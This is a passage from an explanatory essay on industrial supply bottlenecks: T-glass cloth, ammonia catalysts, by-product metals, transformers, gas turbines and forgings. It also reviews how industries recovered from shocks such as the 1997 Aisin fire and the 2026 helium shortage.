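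The plants are not especially large. TOK completed a production plant in South Korea in September 2026 for 101 billion won, or about $73 million (Cheng 2026, *TOK completes KRW101 billion facility in South Korea*). Construction probably takes one to two years, as is typical of factories, and customers then have to qualify the output. An existing maker that copies its own recipe in a second plant should get through qualification much faster than a newcomer, because its customers already know how the material behaves.

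### Glass cloth in chip packages

A large AI chip sits on a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects it to the main circuit board. Many substrates have a core of resin reinforced with glass cloth, with thin layers of insulating film on both sides. Silicon expands very little when heated, so if the core expands much more, the package bends and its connections can break.

T-glass, made by the Japanese company Nittobo, keeps the core flat. It expands by 2.8 ppm per degree Celsius, according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026). Silicon expands by 2.6 and ordinary E-glass by about 5.5. When an 80-millimetre length is heated by 200 degrees, silicon grows by 42 micrometres, T-glass by 45 and E-glass by 88. The resin and copper expand more than any of these, so the glass cloth has to limit their expansion. E-glass works in small, cheap chips, but switching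 to it in a large AI package would cause more warping or require a redesign with smaller packages.

Nittobo melts the glass in electric furnaces at 1,600 to 1,700 °C, draws it into fibres, twists these into yarn and weaves the yarn into very thin cloth. It has about 90 percent of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains*. Taiwan Glass, Grace Fabric and several Chinese firms have tried to make something comparable, but they have struggled to match Nittobo's glass composition and melting method, and too much of their output is unusable for them to compete on a large scale.

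Demand began to exceed supply in 2025. That November, substrate makers in Taiwan expected to be 10 to 20 percent short of T-glass in 2026, according to DIGITIMES. Packages were also getting bigger. The interposer, the layer that links the chips inside a package, doubled in area between two generations of Nvidia processors, according to Tom's Hardware. Waits for laminate, the resin-soaked cloth pressed with copper foil, rose from 8–10 weeks to more than 20.

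Nittobo decided in 2025 to spend 15 billion yen, about $100 million, on a new factory in Fukushima, according to Wang and Strom, in *Nittobo to triple T-Glass cloth capacity by 2027*. The factory will ship its first cloth in July 2027, roughly two years after the decision. Nittobo now plans to triple its 2025 capacity by fiscal 2028, which ends in March 2029, and to reach 3.6 times that capacity a year later, according to Sean (2026), in *What Does Nittobo Do?*. This amounts to doubling about every two years. Sean identifies the yarn-making furnaces as the slowest step. Weaving is easier to expand, and Nittobo is outsourcing some of it to a competitor, Nanya Plastics.

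Nittobo's president has said that "even this expansion will not be enough", according to TrendForce's *Nittobo Raises FY2027 Net Profit Forecast by JPY 3B* (2026). Yet the company plans to invest only 45 billion yen in total, a little under $300 million, in the year to March 2027. Its customers could easily pay for a faster expansion. Caution about future demand may partly explain why they haven't, since the industry's trade association warns that orders could fall in 2027. If the economy were certain to keep doubling, Nittobo would have reason to build much more at once, but the two-year wait for the first cloth would still be a problem.

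The shortage also shows that buyers cannot always secure supplies by outbidding other customers. T-glass prices rose by only 20 to 30 percent, and in August Nittobo had no further increases planned, so it was rationing its cloth by means other than price. Shortages have spread to ordinary circuit boards. Bookings rose 56.1 percent in the year to September 2026 but shipments rose only 13.3 percent, according to Evertiq's *PCB shortage could rival 2021 chip crisis, industry association warns* (2026). The largest data-centre companies have reserved much of the supply, so industrial buyers, probably including most robot makers, are served last. One new copper foil plant in Malaysia, which should bring some relief, will not start production until April 2031.

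### A catalyst for ammonia

Ammonia plants combine nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst, and the ammonia goes into fertiliser, nitric acid, nylon and many other materials. The catalyst maker melts magnetite, an iron ore, with a few percent of alumina and small amounts of potassium and calcium compounds. It then cools the melt and crushes it into granules a few millimetres across. The ammonia plant loads these into its reactor and passes hot hydrogen over them for several days, which removes the oxygen and leaves porous iron. The alumina keeps the pores from collapsing, and the potassium makes the iron surface more active.

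A load of ammonia catalyst usually lasts ten years or more. Sulphur and chlorine can poison it permanently, and heat slowly closes its pores. Used catalyst can catch fire in air, so operators remove it under nitrogen or let its surface oxidise slowly first. A plant that makes 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day and replaces its 100 tonnes of catalyst every ten years would use about 18 grams of catalyst per tonne of ammonia.

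These catalysts last so long that doubling the number of plants within a year would raise orders elevenfold, as it would for grinders. Postponing every replacement would save only one load in eleven. By contrast, the platinum and rhodium gauzes in nitric acid plants last only months, so makers already produce them at a high rate, but each new gauze needs scarce metal.

Production of iron catalyst should be fairly easy to expand. Its ingredients are abundant, and the main equipment is electric furnaces, crushers and sieves. Topsoe, Clariant, Johnson Matthey and several Chinese firms make it. Operators are wary of new suppliers mainly because a bad load can shut down a whole plant.

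The iron catalyst used to make ammonia is itself a substitute for osmium, which Fritz Haber used in his 1909 demonstration of ammonia synthesis. The world's entire stock of osmium was only about 100 kilograms. At the chemical company BASF, Alwin Mittasch's team ran some 6,500 tests on 2,500 materials and found that iron with the right additives worked well enough to replace it. BASF opened the first commercial plant in 1913, so finding the substitute and building the plant took about four years in total, with far slower laboratory methods than today's.

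### By-products

Some materials are too dilute to mine for their own sake. Gallium, which goes into radio chips, LEDs and some power electronics, comes mostly from refineries that turn bauxite into alumina for aluminium. Germanium, for infrared lenses and optical fibre, comes largely from zinc processing and partly from coal ash. Neon, which chipmakers use in lasers, comes from air separation plants that supply steelworks with oxygen. Output depends on the host industry:

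by-product output = host output × amount contained × share recovered

A higher price for a by-product does little to raise output of its host material. Suppose a refinery recovers 40 grams of gallium per tonne of alumina, and gallium sells for $500 a kilogram and alumina for $400 a tonne. The gallium brings in $20 per tonne of alumina, only 5 percent of what the alumina earns. Even if the price of gallium doubled, nobody would open a refinery just to produce it.

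The share of gallium that refineries recover can respond more, because most of them don't extract any. Bauxite contains roughly 50 grams of gallium per tonne, so the roughly 400 million tonnes mined each year hold about 20,000 tonnes. Producers recover 1,000 tonnes or less, nearly all of it in China. If half of the total were recoverable, output could grow about tenfold before further growth required more aluminium production. Adding extraction equipment to existing refineries takes time, but much less than opening new mines.

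If alumina refining doubles, the recoverable gallium roughly doubles too, so balanced growth creates no new shortage. A shortage can arise when each unit of output needs more gallium than before. If that amount rose by 30 percent a year and recoverable gallium started at ten times demand, the surplus would last almost nine years, or nearly nine doublings for an economy that doubles every year. Replacing copper wire with aluminium would increase the gallium supply because it would require more alumina refining, though recycled aluminium would not have this effect because it bypasses the refineries.

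Neon supply depends on how steel is made as well as how much is made. A traditional steelworks uses around 100 cubic metres of oxygen per tonne of steel, and the air that supplies it contains about nine litres of neon. Electric furnaces that melt scrap need less oxygen, so steel output could double while recoverable neon grew by less. Unlike gallium, neon has a fallback, because air is available anywhere and a plant could process it just for the neon. Each litre of neon would require 55 cubic metres of air. At 0.1 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about 55 cents a litre. That is too expensive in normal times but affordable for a chipmaker that would otherwise have to stop production.

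Germanium has substitutes, but they perform less well. Zinc selenide also transmits infrared light, but its refractive index is 2.4, compared with 4.0 for germanium. A thin lens's focusing power depends on the index minus one, so the surfaces of a zinc selenide lens must curve about 2.1 times as steeply to give the same focal length. This makes a sharp image harder to achieve and may require an extra lens. Most robots can do without a thermal camera, and those that need one could carry the slightly bulkier version.

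## Heavy equipment with long delivery times: transformers, turbines and large forgings

Some of the heaviest equipment takes the longest to obtain. New factories need electricity, so an economy that doubles its output needs about twice as much generating and grid equipment, unless it uses power more efficiently. In 2026, buyers of large transformers commonly waited more than two years, and buyers of large gas turbines waited up to five. Most of that wait comes before work on the order begins.

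### Building a large transformer

A transformer changes the voltage of alternating current. It has a steel core with separate coils of copper or aluminium around it, as AVEVA's *How to build a power transformer* explains. Current in one coil magnetises the core, and the changing magnetism drives a current in the other coil. The voltages have the same ratio as the numbers of turns:

V₁ ÷ V₂ = N₁ ÷ N₂

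A power station that generates at 20 kilovolts and feeds a 400-kilovolt line needs a transformer with 20 times as many turns on the line side as on the generator side. Such a transformer can weigh several hundred tonnes.

A transformer's core is a stack of steel sheets about a quarter of a millimetre thick, with insulation between them, because a solid block would waste too much energy as heat. The steel contains about 3 percent silicon, and nearly all its crystals point the same way, which makes it easy to magnetise along the sheet. To align the crystals, mills hold rolled coils of steel at about 1,200 °C until the few with the right orientation grow and replace the rest. With heating and cooling, this takes several days. Cleveland-Cliffs is the only US producer of this steel. According to the opinion piece *Transformer shortages are straining America's power grid* (Dunlop, 2026), the mills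 that make core steel are working at capacity.

The American manufacturer Virginia Transformer says winding the coils takes great skill because a misplaced turn or a slack wire can ruin the insulation. The company has automated part of the job with machines that count the turns, control the wire's tension and brake the lathe.

Paper and pressboard insulate the coils, and both soak up water from the air. To dry them, makers put the core and coils in a vacuum oven and let in hot solvent vapour, which condenses on the cold parts and heats them evenly. The vacuum then draws out the water. Virginia Transformer has three such ovens at its plant in Georgia, and sprays hot oil on transformers too large to fit. If each oven dried one transformer a week, the three could dry about 150 a year. Drying adds days to every order but probably doesn't limit most plants' output.

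Workers next lower the assembly into a steel tank, fill it with oil and fit the remaining parts. Bushings are insulators that carry the current through the tank wall. Inside a high-voltage bushing, layers of metal foil between paper or plastic film spread out the electric field, and a misplaced layer can cause a breakdown. In September 2026, buyers were waiting two years for bushings, according to *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026). The tap changer is a switch that adjusts the number of turns while the transformer is running. It also usually comes from a specialist, such as Reinhausen in Germany.

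Prolec GE Waukesha's *Reliable Manufacturing Process* (2024) lists testing as the last step in making a transformer. Engineers apply a voltage above the working level, imitate lightning with brief pulses and look for small discharges inside the insulation. A failed test can add months, because workers may have to drain the tank, lift out the coils, repair them and dry them again.

In 2010 US buyers waited an average of five to 12 months for a large transformer from a domestic maker and six to 16 months for an imported one, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. The average wait was about 50 weeks in 2021. By mid-2025 it had reached 128 weeks, or 144 weeks for the units that connect power stations to the grid, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited in *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Dunlop cites PwC analysts who put the longest waits at four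 years. Manufacturing methods have hardly changed since 2021, so nearly all of the 78 added weeks must be time spent queueing, either for a transformer maker or for its suppliers.

Demand did not have to grow especially fast to cause this. By Dunlop's figures, demand rose by 274 percent for power-station transformers and 116 percent for substation transformers between 2019 and 2025. It doubled about every three years for the first and every five and a half years for the second, much more slowly than the yearly doubling in Binder's estimate for a robot economy.

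Opening a new transformer plant takes about as long as getting a transformer delivered. Hitachi Energy plans to start building a $528 million plant in Mississippi in late 2026 and begin production in 2029 (Kowalski 2026, *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029*). The plant will be more than twice the size of the company's existing one six miles away, but it won't make the largest transformers.

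### Casting blades for gas turbines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns fuel in it and lets the hot gas expand through rows of blades, which turn a shaft. In the most efficient turbines, the gas reaches about 1,600 °C, well above the melting point of the blades' nickel alloy. The blades don't melt because cooler air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating insulates the outside.

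Most metal is made of many small crystals, and a hot blade under load tends to crack along the boundaries between them. Manufacturers avoid this by casting the most heavily stressed blades as single crystals. They mould wax around a ceramic core shaped like the cooling channels, then dip the wax repeatedly in ceramic slurry and let each coat dry. After melting out the wax and firing the shell, they pour in molten alloy under vacuum.

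A machine then lowers the mould out of the hot zone at a few millimetres a minute, so the metal solidifies from the bottom up. A narrow spiral passage near the bottom lets only one crystal through, and that crystal grows to fill the mould. At three millimetres a minute, a 300-millimetre blade solidifies in 100 minutes. Most of the weeks it takes to make a blade are spent drying the shell, dissolving the core with caustic chemicals, heat-treating the blade and inspecting it. Foundries also lose output because they reject castings with stray crystals, which are more common in large castings.

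Manufacturers then coat the blade with a metal layer that resists oxidation and a ceramic layer of zirconia containing a little yttrium, a rare-earth metal. BloombergNEF lists rare-earth supply among the industry's concerns, along with single-crystal blades, forgings, special alloys and skilled labour. It finds that turbine deliveries now depend on these inputs more than on final assembly.

Howmet Aerospace, Precision Castparts, Consolidated Precision Products and Doncasters dominate Western production of turbine blades and vanes, according to Business Report's *AI boom spins up demand for turbine makers*. They also supply aircraft engine makers, which have long order books of their own. The rotor, which carries the blades, needs large forged discs. In POWER Magazine's *Gas Turbine Supply Chain Bottlenecks Could Reshape the Generation Mix*, experts at EPRI, a US electricity research institute,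 name rotor forgings and the blades that get hottest as the main bottlenecks. Siemens Energy staff named much the same bottlenecks in Instrumental's *Turbine Manufacturing is a Limiting Factor in the AI Datacenter Build Out*.

### Forging the largest pieces of steel

The largest forgings weigh more than 100 tonnes and go into generator shafts, steam turbines and nuclear reactors. The steelmaker melts scrap in an electric furnace, removes hydrogen under vacuum because it can crack the finished steel, and pours the metal into an iron mould. The biggest ingots weigh more than 600 tonnes. They solidify from the outside in, and the time this takes rises with the square of their thickness:

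solidification time ∝ thickness²

An ingot twice as thick takes four times as long to solidify. Nearly the same rule applies to heating the steel through to its centre, which the forge has to do several times. At forging temperatures, heat takes about two days to reach the centre of a cylinder two metres across. Robots can't shorten the heating time by much, but a forge with more furnaces can heat more pieces at once.

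Once the ingot reaches about 1,200 °C, a press squeezes it a little at a time while a manipulator turns it. This closes pores and breaks up coarse crystals. The steel soon becomes too cool to shape and has to be reheated, so forging can take weeks. The maker cuts off both ends of the ingot, where impurities collect, and the finished part may weigh half as much as the ingot, or less. The forging then needs heat treatment, quenching in water or oil, tempering, machining and an ultrasonic inspection. If the inspection reveals a deep flaw, the maker may have to start again with a new ingot.

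Only a few firms have a press of about 14,000 tonnes of force or more, along with furnaces and cranes to match. They include Japan Steel Works, Doosan Enerbility in South Korea and several Chinese companies. Gas turbine discs are much smaller than reactor vessels, so more forges can make them, but the turbine makers must approve each source. Forges publish few delivery times. POWER Magazine's *Cracking the Power Supply Chain Code* reports severe constraints on rotor forgings but gives no waiting times.

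Forging capacity has expanded quickly at least once. In the years before 2011, many countries were planning new reactors, and Japan Steel Works added a second 14,000-tonne press and roughly tripled its capacity for reactor forgings in about four years. That rate is equivalent to doubling about every two and a half years. The Fukushima accident then eliminated much of the expected demand.

### How much of the wait is queueing

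The average wait can be estimated from two figures:

average wait = backlog ÷ yearly output

Delivery time includes manufacturing time. If a product takes six months to make and arrives three years after it is ordered, the order waits two and a half years before work starts.

In mid-2026 GE Vernova, one of the three leading turbine makers, had 116 gigawatts (GW) of gas turbines on order or reserved, up from 100 GW three months earlier (GE Vernova, 2026). It had planned to be producing 20 GW a year by then, and at that rate the backlog would take 5.8 years to clear. The company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*), which fits this estimate well if output rises to 24 GW a year by 2028, as planned.

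If a turbine takes a year and a half to make, including its castings and forgings, and production runs at 20 GW a year, then 30 GW of the backlog is already in production and 86 GW has yet to start. The table shows how long the last buyer in the queue would wait.

| Production started each year | Queue before work starts | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 GW | 4.3 years | 5.8 years |
| 40 GW, available immediately | 2.2 years | 3.7 years |
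| 40 GW, available after two years | 3.2 years | 4.7 years |

Doubling manufacturing capacity halves the time buyers spend in the queue, but not the time it takes to make each turbine. If the new capacity takes two years to build, the last buyer in the queue gets a turbine only about a year earlier.

A buyer who joins the queue later could still face a longer wait if orders keep outpacing production. GE Vernova signed contracts for 52 GW in the first nine months of 2026, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). At that rate of about 69 GW a year, the queue would have grown even if capacity had doubled to 40 GW a year.

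Buyers may have placed some of those orders because the queue is long. Those who expect a five-year wait have good reason to reserve early, and perhaps to reserve more than they need. Chevron ordered seven large turbines about two years before it signed the contract to supply their electricity to Microsoft, Global Data Center Hub reports. By October, GE Vernova's chief executive was reporting a slowdown in orders and reservations (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*).

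### Why makers have been slow to expand

Turbine makers remember how demand fell after the last boom. US orders for heavy-duty turbines reached 51 GW in 2025, a level last seen in the early 2000s, but S&P Global puts the average over the past 20 years at less than 10 GW a year. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's factories could make about 400 large gas turbines a year, while customers wanted about 110. Siemens and GE cut thousands of jobs. The industry may therefore once have had some of the capacity it needs in 2026.

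BloombergNEF warns that another glut could follow if AI needs less power than expected or batteries get cheaper. A new factory pays off only if demand stays high for many years (Turbomachinery Magazine, 2025), and each parts supplier faces the same risk. GE Vernova plans to increase output from 20 to 24 GW in about two years, which is cautious for a company with such a long backlog. At that pace, output would take more than seven years to double.

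Assured demand would remove makers' fear of a glut, and capable robots would end the shortage of winders, welders and foundry workers, but makers would still have an interest in keeping prices high. A firm with few rivals may earn more by expanding slowly. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025.

Competition makes that strategy riskier. Ansaldo Energia of Italy has returned to the US market while the three leading makers expand, according to *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market* (Patel, 2026). Doosan has overtaken Siemens Energy in number of US gas turbine orders, according to ServerNews. Doosan began developing its own large turbine in 2013 and completed the first in 2019, so a newcomer took about six years, even with long experience making steam turbines and forgings.

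Even with free labour and assured demand, suppliers would still need time to expand. A second assembly hall can't increase turbine output without more blades, and a blade foundry needs more furnaces, ceramic cores and alloy to make them. But suppliers hesitate to expand for largely the same reasons as turbine makers, so assured demand would encourage them all to expand at once. If a foundry takes two years to build and an assembly hall takes one, building them at the same time takes two years instead of three.

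Expansion takes longer when one project has to wait for the output of another. For example, forging presses contain huge steel columns and cylinders, which themselves come from heavy forges and foundries. Press builders can partly avoid this dependence by assembling frames from thick plates or from smaller pieces bound with steel wire.

Buying a supplier does not by itself add capacity. Martucci reports that GE Vernova agreed in October 2026 to pay $9 billion for Trench, a maker of bushings and other high-voltage equipment. The price is about 17 times the cost of Hitachi Energy's new transformer plant. The purchase may secure GE Vernova's own supply, but other transformer makers will still need bushings.

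### Smaller units, other generators and repairs

Buyers can use several small transformers instead of one large one. More factories can make them, and they are easier to transport. Standard designs also save engineering time and let makers start before a buyer has signed. The cost is extra material, because a transformer's weight rises more slowly than its power rating:

material ∝ rating^0.75

By this rule of thumb, two half-size transformers need 19 percent more material than one large one, and four quarter-size transformers need 41 percent more. Buyers could easily afford the extra material, but if the supply of core steel limits production, building smaller units makes the shortage worse.

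Rebuilding old transformers saves core steel. Workers replace the coils and can keep the original core about 90 percent of the time, according to a remanufacturer quoted by Electric Energy Online. But the supply of old transformers is limited, and after the robot economy doubled a few times, it would be small compared with the demand for new ones.

A solid-state transformer needs much less core steel than a conventional one because its electronics raise the frequency of the current before it reaches the core. For a given voltage, number of turns and magnetic flux density, the core's cross-section is inversely proportional to frequency. Raising the frequency from 50 to 5,000 cycles a second would therefore cut the cross-section a hundredfold, although high-frequency cores usually use other materials and lower flux densities, which reduces the saving. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova has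 an order for a 6-megawatt unit from a large data-centre company. Large grid transformers handle hundreds of megawatts, so solid-state units would have to handle far more power to replace them, and they would shift demand from core steel to power chips.

Some data centres avoid the wait for large gas turbines by using smaller ones derived from aircraft engines, which Turbomachinery Magazine's *Gas Turbine Industry 10-Year Outlook* describes as increasingly popular. BloombergNEF notes that these have bottlenecks too, because their makers compete with the aerospace, defence and oil industries for parts. S&P Global finds that developers also favour simple-cycle plants, which are faster to build because they lack the boiler and steam turbine that combined-cycle plants use to generate more electricity from exhaust heat. But a combined-cycle plant gets about a third of its power from steam, so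 a simple-cycle plant of the same capacity needs about 50 percent more gas turbine capacity, which lengthens the wait for other buyers.

Solar panels and batteries need no turbine blades or large forgings. They still need transformers, though many of these can be small. An economy short of turbines could therefore build mostly solar power, if it had enough land and could either store electricity or run some of its factories only by day.

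Makers can also weld several smaller forgings together instead of making one very large one. Ansaldo's largest gas turbine, for example, has a welded rotor. Thick welds used to be slow because welders had to build them up in many layers and inspect them along the way. In 2024 the British company Sheffield Forgemasters used an electron beam to complete four thick welds on a demonstration vessel for a small reactor in less than 24 hours, work it said would normally take about a year. The welds still need inspection, and a reactor operator would need approval to use them, but the method could let forges with smaller presses make parts for much larger machines.

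## When one small supplier stops an industry

Shortages of transformers and turbine blades build up over years, but a fire, an earthquake or an export ban can cut off an input suddenly. Such events are close to experiments in how fast an industry can replace an input it depends on. The best-documented one involved a brake part that cost about $5.

### The Aisin fire

On 1 February 1997, a fire destroyed the production lines for proportioning valves at an Aisin Seiki factory in Japan. Aisin is a parts maker partly owned by Toyota. The valve, about the size of a cigarette packet, limits the pressure on a car's rear brakes so that the wheels don't skid. Aisin made 99 percent of Toyota's supply, according to *Toyota Motor Shows Its Mettle After Fire Destroys Parts Plant* (Reitman 1997). The plant normally made 32,500 valves a day for Toyota and several other carmakers, according to *Self-Organization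 and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet 1997), which drew on interviews with managers at six of the firms involved.

Toyota kept little stock because its suppliers delivered parts just before it needed them. Nishiguchi and Beaudet put the stock at two or three days' worth, while Reitman reports that most plants had enough for four hours. By Tuesday nearly all of Toyota's assembly lines had stopped. Toyota estimated that new machines would take six months to arrive.

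Aisin had made the valves on transfer machines, which carry a part through a fixed series of dedicated drills. It sent its drawings to other firms rather than wait for new transfer machines, and 62 firms agreed to make valves on machining centres, computer-controlled machines that change their own tools and can cut many kinds of part. These firms had to write their own programs and find or make special drills. About 150 more firms helped indirectly, including 70 machine-tool makers, which gathered machines from showrooms and other customers' orders.

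The first sample came on Monday from Koritsu Sangyo, a supplier with 320 employees, which began volume production the next day. Toyota reopened its first plants on Thursday. A little over two weeks after the fire, the Toyota group was building 15,500 vehicles a day, as originally planned.

The emergency production was very inefficient. Denso, Toyota's largest supplier, used about 40 machining centres to make 2,200 valves a day, and the bearing maker Taiho used 50 to make 2,000. At those rates, replacing Aisin's whole output would have taken 600 to 800 machining centres. The sewing-machine maker Brother needed ten minutes to cut each valve and five to inspect it. Aisin repaired its transfer machines by mid-March and was making nearly all the valves again by the end of the month. Toyota lost production of about 70,000 vehicles but made up most of it later with overtime.

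### Chips, paint and fuel lines

The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan on 11 March 2011 damaged one of Renesas's main chip factories, at Naka, north-east of Tokyo. Renesas made about 40 percent of the world's car microcontrollers, the small computers that run engines, brakes and airbags. Carmakers and equipment suppliers sent as many as 2,500 people a day to help with repairs. Production restarted on 1 June, but Renesas didn't restore its supply until about the end of September, even with help from other factories. Much of that delay was unavoidable, because wafers take months to process.

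The same earthquake closed the only plant making Xirallic, a glittering pigment that the German company Merck produced near the Fukushima nuclear power station. Carmakers on three continents used paints that contained it. The plant restarted in May, about two months later. In the meantime, Ford told its dealers to stop ordering one shade of black and limited some reds, but the damage was small because carmakers could keep building cars in other colours and buyers could accept them.

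On 31 March 2012, an explosion at a plant owned by the German chemical company Evonik killed two workers and wrecked the unit that made cyclododecatriene, the starting material for a plastic called nylon-12. Carmakers use nylon-12 for fuel and brake lines because it resists fuel and absorbs little water. Estimates of how much of the world's supply depended on Evonik ranged from about a quarter to a half.

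Within three weeks, about 200 people from carmakers and their suppliers met near Detroit to agree on a faster way to test replacements. Firms made their stocks last longer and switched some parts to related plastics, including a nylon made from castor oil. These measures prevented a general halt in car production until Evonik restarted the unit eight or nine months after the explosion.

### Neon and helium

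Until 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon. Both stopped when Russia invaded. Chip factories kept running on stocks, and producers in China and elsewhere sold more neon at much higher prices. By October, the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix was getting about 40 percent of its neon from domestic producers. Neon prices had also soared in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, and some chipmakers had since found other suppliers or learned to use less.

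Helium has proved harder to replace in 2026. Producers extract it from natural gas, and Qatar, one of the largest producers, does so at its gas export plants. The Iran War has cut off about 30 percent of world supply, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Taiwan was especially exposed because it bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, 2026).

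The remaining helium has been redirected, which shares out the shortage but doesn't replace the missing gas. The United States became the leading source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). But China temporarily banned exports in July to protect its own users (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*), and Europe still faced a squeeze in late October (Euronews, 2026, *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze*).

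Air is a possible backup source of neon but a poor one of helium. It contains less than a third as much helium as neon, so extracting a litre of helium would take about 190 cubic metres of air. At the electricity use and price assumed earlier for neon, this would cost about $1.90 a litre, more than a hundred times the normal price of helium. According to Marketplace, other non-reactive gases would also be far more expensive than helium.

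### Supplies withheld by governments

In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth metals and for magnets that contain them. Its magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week, and Suzuki stopped building one of its small cars in Japan.

Elon Musk said in April that the controls were also affecting production of Tesla's Optimus robot, because China wanted assurances that the magnets would not go to military use. Robot makers use very little of China's magnet output, but a licence requirement can block small purchases as easily as large ones.

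Magnet exports recovered by August because China granted more licences, not because anyone had built new plants. Engineers can partly work around such controls. The rare earths on the April list include dysprosium and terbium, which help a magnet keep its strength when hot. A motor with larger magnets or better cooling can often do without them, though the motor will be heavier.

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, lost much of its supply in October 2025. The Dutch government had taken control of important decisions at the company in late September, and China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant, which finished about 70 percent of the company's chips. Most of them are diodes and transistors that cost a few cents each, and Nexperia supplied perhaps 40 percent of those that carmakers use. Honda stopped production at a plant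 in Mexico at the end of October and cut production in the United States and Canada. China began allowing exports again in early November.

A year later, Nexperia's chips are scarce again. This time the company is "totally oversubscribed" because chipmakers are shifting capacity to data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Chipmakers Warn AI Demand Is Creating Bottlenecks in Automotive Supply Chain* (2026).

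The table lists the cases by how long recovery took.

| Input | Supply affected | Main routes to recovery | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake valves, 1997 | 99 percent of Toyota's supply | Other makers, then repair | About 2 weeks to full car production |
| Nexperia chips, 2025 | Most of the company's output | Stocks, then renewed exports | About 5 weeks until exports resumed |
| Xirallic pigment, 2011 | All | Other colours, then repair | About 2 months to restart |
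| Rare-earth magnets, 2025 | Most of world supply | Export licences | About 4 months |
| Renesas microcontrollers, 2011 | A main plant of the largest maker | Repair and other plants | About 6 months |
| Nylon-12, 2012 | A quarter to a half | Stocks and substitutes, then repair | 8 to 9 months to restart |
| Chip-grade neon, 2022 | About half | Stocks and other makers | Most of a year, without a general stoppage |
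| Helium, 2026 | About 30 percent | Other sources, in part | Still short after at least 4 months |

None of these industries recovered mainly through redesign, probably because a new design needs testing too and the old supply often returns before the new design is ready.

### Why valves took days and chips took months

A factory stops only if its stock runs out before a replacement arrives:

length of stoppage = time taken by the fastest route − time the stock lasts

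A few days' stock of valves helped two other Aisin customers avoid stopping production. Isuzu had five days' worth and Suzuki three or four, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Toyota Group and the Aisin Fire*. Both could also switch production to models that used other valves.

The replacement valves arrived quickly because hundreds of workshops already had the machines to make them. The design was mature and, according to MIT Sloan Management Review, Aisin's technology was neither especially advanced nor proprietary, so other firms could learn much of what they needed from a faxed drawing. A valve also takes only minutes to cut, so the new makers could find and correct a mistake on the same day. Aisin assembled and inspected all the valves itself, so Toyota did not have to qualify dozens of new suppliers.

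Renesas and Evonik had none of these advantages. A microcontroller is designed for one factory's process, and moving production to another factory means adapting the design, waiting months for wafers and repeating the carmaker's tests. Cyclododecatriene is made in a plant built for that purpose, and a chemical company with idle tanks and pumps can't simply start making it.

Nishiguchi and Beaudet attribute the fast recovery mainly to skills that Toyota's suppliers had built up over years of solving problems together. The suppliers also had strong reasons to help, since they were losing money every day Toyota stayed closed. It's impossible to tell from one fire how much of the speed came from good suppliers and how much from a part that was easy to make. But comparison with the other cases suggests that the part mattered a great deal, because Toyota's network had the same skills in 2011 and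 still waited months for microcontrollers.

By this reasoning, many of a robot's housings, shafts and brackets should be as easy to replace as the valve. Ground screws and flexible bearings would take longer to replace because fewer firms own the right grinders. Chips, magnets and special plastics would probably take longest.

### Measuring the damage

Three statistical studies measure how losses spread among firms more generally. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, examined 41 US natural disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each caused more than $1 billion of damage. US rules require listed companies to name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales. Barrot and Sauvagnat used these disclosures to compare firms that had a supplier in a disaster area with firms that did not. They excluded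 suppliers within 300 miles of the customer, because the same disaster might have hit both.

A disaster at a supplier cut the customer's yearly sales growth by 2 to 3 percentage points, from an average of about 10 percent. Losing 3 percent of a quarter's sales is equivalent to about three days without sales. The effect was large given that the suppliers in the sample accounted for only about 2.5 percent of their customers' costs. Each dollar of sales that suppliers lost cost their customers $2.40. Customers' sales did not rebound afterwards, so most customers, unlike Toyota, apparently never made up the loss.

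The effect depended on how hard the supplier was to replace. Customers' growth fell by 4 to 5 percentage points when the supplier's industry made mostly differentiated goods, but by a statistically insignificant 0.2 points when it made mostly standard goods. Barrot and Sauvagnat found a weaker version of this pattern when they classified suppliers by research spending or patents instead. The suppliers' own growth fell by roughly 3 to 5 points, similar to the fall for customers of specialised suppliers. The fixed-recipe rule predicts that customers and suppliers will suffer the same percentage loss when an input has no other source. The match is only approximate because the study locates each supplier by its headquarters, and its factories may be elsewhere.

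Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced losses from the 2011 earthquake further along the supply chain. They used a credit agency's records of who supplied whom, covering about half of all Japanese firms, and compared firms linked to the disaster area with firms further away in the network. Growth in the following year fell by 3.8 percentage points among customers of firms in the area and by 2.8 points among those customers' customers. Losses also spread to suppliers of firms in the area, whose growth fell by 3.1 points, and to those suppliers' suppliers, whose growth fell by 2.1 points.

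The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6 percent of Japan's output. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the disaster cut national growth by 0.47 percentage points. Without supply links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the loss in their model was 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled it. Even so, one of the largest earthquakes on record cost Japan less than half a percent of its yearly output by this estimate.

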